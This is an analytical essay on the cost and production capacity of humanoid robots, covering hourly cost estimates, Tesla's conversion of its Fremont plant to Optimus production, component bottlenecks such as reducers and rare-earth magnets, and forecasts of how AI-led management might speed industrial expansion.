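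For most buyers, the purchase price matters less than the cost of an hour's work. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, which is 26,280 hours. A $10,000 robot then costs about $0.40 an hour and a $2,000 robot about $0.08. He also counts maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year, which doubles those figures, and electricity at about $0.03 an hour.

Todd also included the cost of running the AI. He assumed a robot would process 180,000 tokens (fragments of text or image data) an hour, which would have cost about $10 with OpenAI's most expensive model when he wrote. He expected efficiency to improve about threefold each year, which would bring the hourly cost of the AI below two cents within six years. He estimated a total cost of less than $1 an hour, and perhaps less than $0.20, while Roland Berger projects about $2 an hour.

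Today's robots work far less than that. They run for two to eight hours per charge, according to Roland Berger. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated the cost of using a G1 to move plastic bins in a warehouse, assuming two shifts a day and a two-year life. With five-day weeks, that is 8,320 hours of shifts.

| Purchase price | Per hour, three years around the clock | Per hour, two years of two shifts |
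|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | $3.61 | $11.42 |
| $27,300 | $1.04 | $3.28 |
| $10,000 | $0.38 | $1.20 |
| $1,600 | $0.06 | $0.19 |

These amounts cover only the purchase. Todd assumes that maintenance costs fall with the price of the robot, which is doubtful because a technician doesn't charge less to visit a cheaper machine. One $200 visit a month would add $0.27 an hour to the cost of a robot working around the clock, which is more than Todd's total hourly cost for a $2,000 robot.

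Hands could be a bigger problem. Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in volume use. Even at the $1,400 a pair it projects for 2035, replacing the hands over a robot's three-year life would cost at least $2,800, more than the price of a $1,600 robot. Hands would have to become much more durable, as well as cheaper, for Todd's estimate to hold.

Supervision costs even more. Someone earning $25 an hour to look after ten robots would add $2.50 to the hourly cost of each. Knuhtsen and colleagues assumed that a person would control the G1 remotely the whole time, and that a service contract would cost 15% of the purchase price each year. They still put the cost below $30 an hour, their figure for a human worker. At the shift hours above, the robot and its service contract cost only about $4 an hour, so most of the rest is presumably the operator's pay.

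Shulman assumes that AI can control the robots without human help. If he is right, owners won't have to pay an operator. Robots could eventually do much of the repair work too. Until then, cutting the price of a G1 from $27,300 to $1,600 would save its owner only about $4 an hour.

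## Whether car factories could be turned over to robots

Cheap robots would matter much less if manufacturers could make only a few million a year. Todd estimates that converted car factories could make about 840 million a year, assuming conversion loses half of their capacity. That is about nine robots for every car the factories used to make.

His method assumes that a plant's output in kilograms stays roughly constant when its product changes. But an assembly plant's output depends on how many parts go into each product and how long each part takes to fit, and connecting a cable takes about as long in a robot as in a car. A robot maker would also have little use for some of a car plant's most expensive equipment, such as the paint shop and the presses that stamp body panels.

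A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* pointed out that some plants would keep making cars because people would still want them. Todd replied that converting half of the plants would still produce about half a billion robots a year. The assumption about weight could change the total much more than the share of plants converted.

### Robots per square foot

Denain and Rivière estimated factory output from floor space. Their main example is RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant in Oregon where Agility Robotics makes humanoids. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year, and they assumed the plant would reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. They found a similar figure at a factory for four-legged robots. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

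On this measure, plants that now make 90 million cars would make about 81 million robots if converted, roughly a tenth of Todd's estimate. Each square foot would produce about 7 kg of robots a year instead of 150 kg of cars.

The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes 12 to 40 times RoboFab's actual output, which is only about 150 to 500 robots a year. If every car plant in the world made robots at RoboFab's actual rate, the total would be 2 to 6 million a year.

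But RoboFab is an early factory for a product with few buyers, and a robot takes up far less room than a car. A mature plant could plausibly do much better than 0.09 per square foot. It would need to reach about 0.94 to match Todd's figure.

### What wartime factories achieved

Both Shulman and Todd cite the Second World War as a precedent. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after several sudden jumps in demand. The last column of the table below shows how long it would take, at the faster rate, to go from 60,000 humanoids a year (TechNode's forecast for 2026) to a billion a year.

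| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to a billion humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 9.4 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6.5 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 15 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 6.3 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 35 |
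| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 18 |

None of these rates would produce a billion robots a year within five years, which would take sevenfold growth every year. Robot production could grow faster than these rates, because governments wanted only so many tanks, while a robot that could do most physical jobs would have a far bigger market. It could also grow more slowly without a wartime government to order companies to change their products.

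Some of the most famous wartime output came from new buildings. Ford made B-24 bombers at Willow Run, a huge Michigan plant it began building in 1941, and Chrysler made tanks in a new plant near Detroit. Carmakers also converted many older factories, often to make engines, trucks and parts. The companies' managers, engineers and suppliers were at least as useful as their assembly lines.

Moving production to Ford did not give the B-24 bomber a car's price per kilogram. A B-24 weighed about 16.5 tonnes empty and cost the government roughly $200,000 to $300,000, or $12 to $18 per kilogram. That was 20 to 30 times the price per kilogram of an ordinary new car shortly before the war, which was about $0.60. A bomber is a more extreme case than a robot, because it needed four large engines and Ford made thousands of bombers, compared with millions of cars.

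### Louisville and Fremont

Refitting a factory is fairly quick when the product stays similar. Denain and Rivière say a full refit of an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. As an example, they say Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. But when Ford announced the project in 2025, it planned to launch the first model, a mid-size pickup, in 2027, so the 8 to 10 months is better treated as a planned time than an actual one. The refitted plant will also still make vehicles, so it will need the same kinds of body and paint shops.

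Converting a plant saves the most time in Western countries, where a new factory usually takes two years or more to build. In China, Denain and Rivière think a new one could take as little as 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Chinese companies, which ship more than 97% of the world's humanoids, would therefore benefit least from conversion.

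Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a much closer test of Shulman's idea. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 to make room for production of its Optimus robot. Crews took 46 days to strip out the old lines, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). They removed the robot arms and conveyors, broke up the concrete pits and began laying new reinforcing steel.

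Tesla replaced the old car lines with modular lines, some of them bought in Germany, and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). It kept the building and many of the staff, but seems to have kept very little of the car-making equipment. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the old lines to the robot program, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

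The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had grown roughly tenfold in recent months. In Lambert's summary of that report, Tesla made a few dozen robots a week during testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

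Tesla was more guarded in public. In its October update, Tesla called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). On December 4, EconoTimes reported in *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) that Musk now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. That would be about a year and a half after the last cars left the line.

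Tesla has had more difficulty with making the robots and their parts than with the factory building. Lambert describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line, and suppliers that can't maintain quality at volume. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. It plans to sell a later version, which must first pass stricter durability tests.

Tesla's Fremont plant also provides a direct check on Todd's figure of nine robots per car. Tesla used to report that its Model S and X lines could make 100,000 cars a year. The table below compares that capacity with Tesla's robot output and targets, and applies each robots-per-car ratio to plants that make 90 million cars.

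| Basis | Robots per car of former capacity | Robots a year, all car plants |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's eventual target for Fremont | 10 | 900 million |
| Equal weight, with half the capacity lost | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Floor space, using 60% of RoboFab's target | 0.9 | 81 million |
| Fremont at 1,000 robots a week | 0.5 | 47 million |
| Fremont at 400 a week, roughly the August rate | 0.2 | 19 million |
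| RoboFab's actual output | 0.02 to 0.07 | 2 to 6 million |

Tesla's target is almost exactly what Todd's method predicts, so Todd is not the only one who thinks a plant could make many more robots than cars. However, Fremont would have to increase its August output about fiftyfold to meet the target, and Musk often reaches his targets late. If Fremont makes even 200,000 robots a year, the floor-space estimate will look too low.

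Tesla is putting up a new building in Texas for its larger Optimus plant. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that workers started on a cleared site in late March and had completed most of the main steel frame by September. The long-term plan is to make 10 million robots a year there. Denain and Rivière calculate that making this many would take about 110 million square feet, or around 20 Tesla-sized plants. Either Tesla is far too optimistic or a purpose-built factory can make many more robots per square foot than Denain and Rivière assume.

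### Reducers, magnets and other parts

Car plants buy many of their parts, and so would robot plants. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each major component with the number a humanoid needs. Their ceilings on robot production assume that robot makers could buy all of the existing supply, which is generous because other industries use these parts too.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
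|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Reducers are the tightest limit on robot production. Factories make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid in this estimate has six, mostly in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and each robot needs four. Either supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year, and converting car assembly plants would not raise that limit.

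More elaborate hands would make the shortage worse. The robot in this estimate has fairly simple hands, and Denain and Rivière think that widespread use of hands like those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. Simpler joints like Unitree's would ease the shortage, so the ceiling of 500,000 depends partly on robot design.

Factories can also make more reducers. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped suddenly. Chinese companies are already investing heavily. But even if output grew thirtyfold every three years, it would take almost seven years to reach enough reducers for a billion humanoids a year.

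Carmakers' suppliers could provide extra capacity. Factories that make automatic gearboxes already cut planetary gears in enormous numbers, although usually to looser tolerances than a robot joint needs. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, and Tuopu, a Chinese supplier of chassis parts, have moved into actuators for humanoids. Converting plants like theirs might raise robot output more than converting car assembly plants.

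Tesla's experience suggests that turning car factories over to robots will take time. Musk said in Tesla's second-quarter call with investors (2026) that no supply chain existed for Optimus parts, so the company had to create one or make the parts itself. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. Some of the new suppliers come from outside the car industry. *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026) relays a report that Taiwanese companies will provide strain-wave reducers and complete joint modules, and names Mirle Automation and Asia Optical among the likely suppliers.

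Batteries look less worrying, because making a billion robots a year would roughly double the demand for them. An Optimus battery holds about 2.3 kWh, so a billion robots would need 2.3 billion kWh. The world already makes about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, according to Denain and Rivière. This increase is much smaller than the one Todd mentioned in the discussion under *Once robots can do physical jobs*, where he cited a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

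Magnets could be a much more serious problem at that scale. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that humanoids need neodymium, a rare-earth metal used in the strong magnets of compact electric motors. If each robot used 3 kg of these magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, about 1% of what the world makes in a year. Eighty million would need 240,000 tonnes, or nearly all of it, and a billion would need around ten times current annual output. China makes most of the supply. Motors with weaker magnets are heavier for the same force, which is a disadvantage in an arm or a leg.

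Denain and Rivière combined these limits to forecast production in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Even 15 million is less than 2% of Todd's figure.

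### How much AI could speed this up

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers carry out the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Shulman assumes that AI systems that are better than any human expert do the planning and engineering. The forecast by Denain and Rivière is therefore good evidence against a billion robots by 2030 under human management, but it doesn't settle what would happen in Shulman's scenario.

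Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed the two cases with Todd under *Once robots can do physical jobs*. He guessed that with only humans in charge and a wartime level of effort, output could grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. Todd broadly agreed, but noted that industry had not quite managed that pace in the war.

Kokotajlo's reading of the history was less favourable than his guess. He thought American output of combat aircraft had grown tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production grew at the same rate from 10,000 a year, it would take about 15 years to reach a billion.

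Kokotajlo expected robot production to reach a billion a year within about a year if superintelligent AI were in charge and governments waived red tape. He imagined an AI studying decades of data from carmakers and robotics companies, then taking a week to produce a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and bring output to about a million robots a year. He also argued that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so bottlenecks can't be as strict as people suppose, and a superintelligence should outpace SpaceX by at least the same factor.

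Todd thought a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, and in his essay he guessed 2 to 10 times. If output grew five times as fast as American tank production did in wartime, it would go from 60,000 humanoids a year to a billion in about 1.3 years, so Kokotajlo's forecast is reasonable if one accepts that speed-up.

The comparison with SpaceX is weak evidence that the work could go five times as fast as the best companies manage, because it suggests only that a very good company can be five times as fast as a mediocre one. Tesla, which has the same chief executive as SpaceX, still expects to need about 18 months at Fremont. AI could probably shorten the time engineers spend there fixing the robot's hands and misaligned parts. It would have more trouble shortening the wait for new gear-cutting machines, because their makers would have to expand their own factories, but it might redesign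 the robot to need fewer of those machines.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that once AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots could at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

Forethought reached this figure in two ways. The first was to compare the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of the factories and machines it uses. The ratio is about one to two, which suggests that machinery could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might make that two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less.

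The second calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of a $40,000-a-year laborer. It works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it produces $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Rapidly building new factories is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and replacing human mental work with AI lowers it to about one year. Forethought gives this calculation less weight and describes the whole note as rough. A LessWrong commenter on *the industrial explosion* thought the predicted pace was much too slow and that the note underrated superintelligence.

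Forethought also estimates that AI could raise the output of human manual workers about tenfold before robots replace them. Workers would be twice as productive, better management would triple output, and people leaving office jobs would double the workforce. If reducer factories could achieve the full tenfold increase, the limit would rise from 500,000 humanoids a year to 5 million. They probably couldn't without new equipment, because a gear-grinding machine has a maximum speed, however good its operator is.

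Humanoid production is currently more than doubling each year, so a yearly doubling matters mainly after manufacturers have used up the existing plants and suppliers. If conversion first brought output to 80 million robots a year, yearly doubling would bring it to a billion in less than four years. Starting from the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, it would take about seven years. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after one to five doublings, which would shorten both times.
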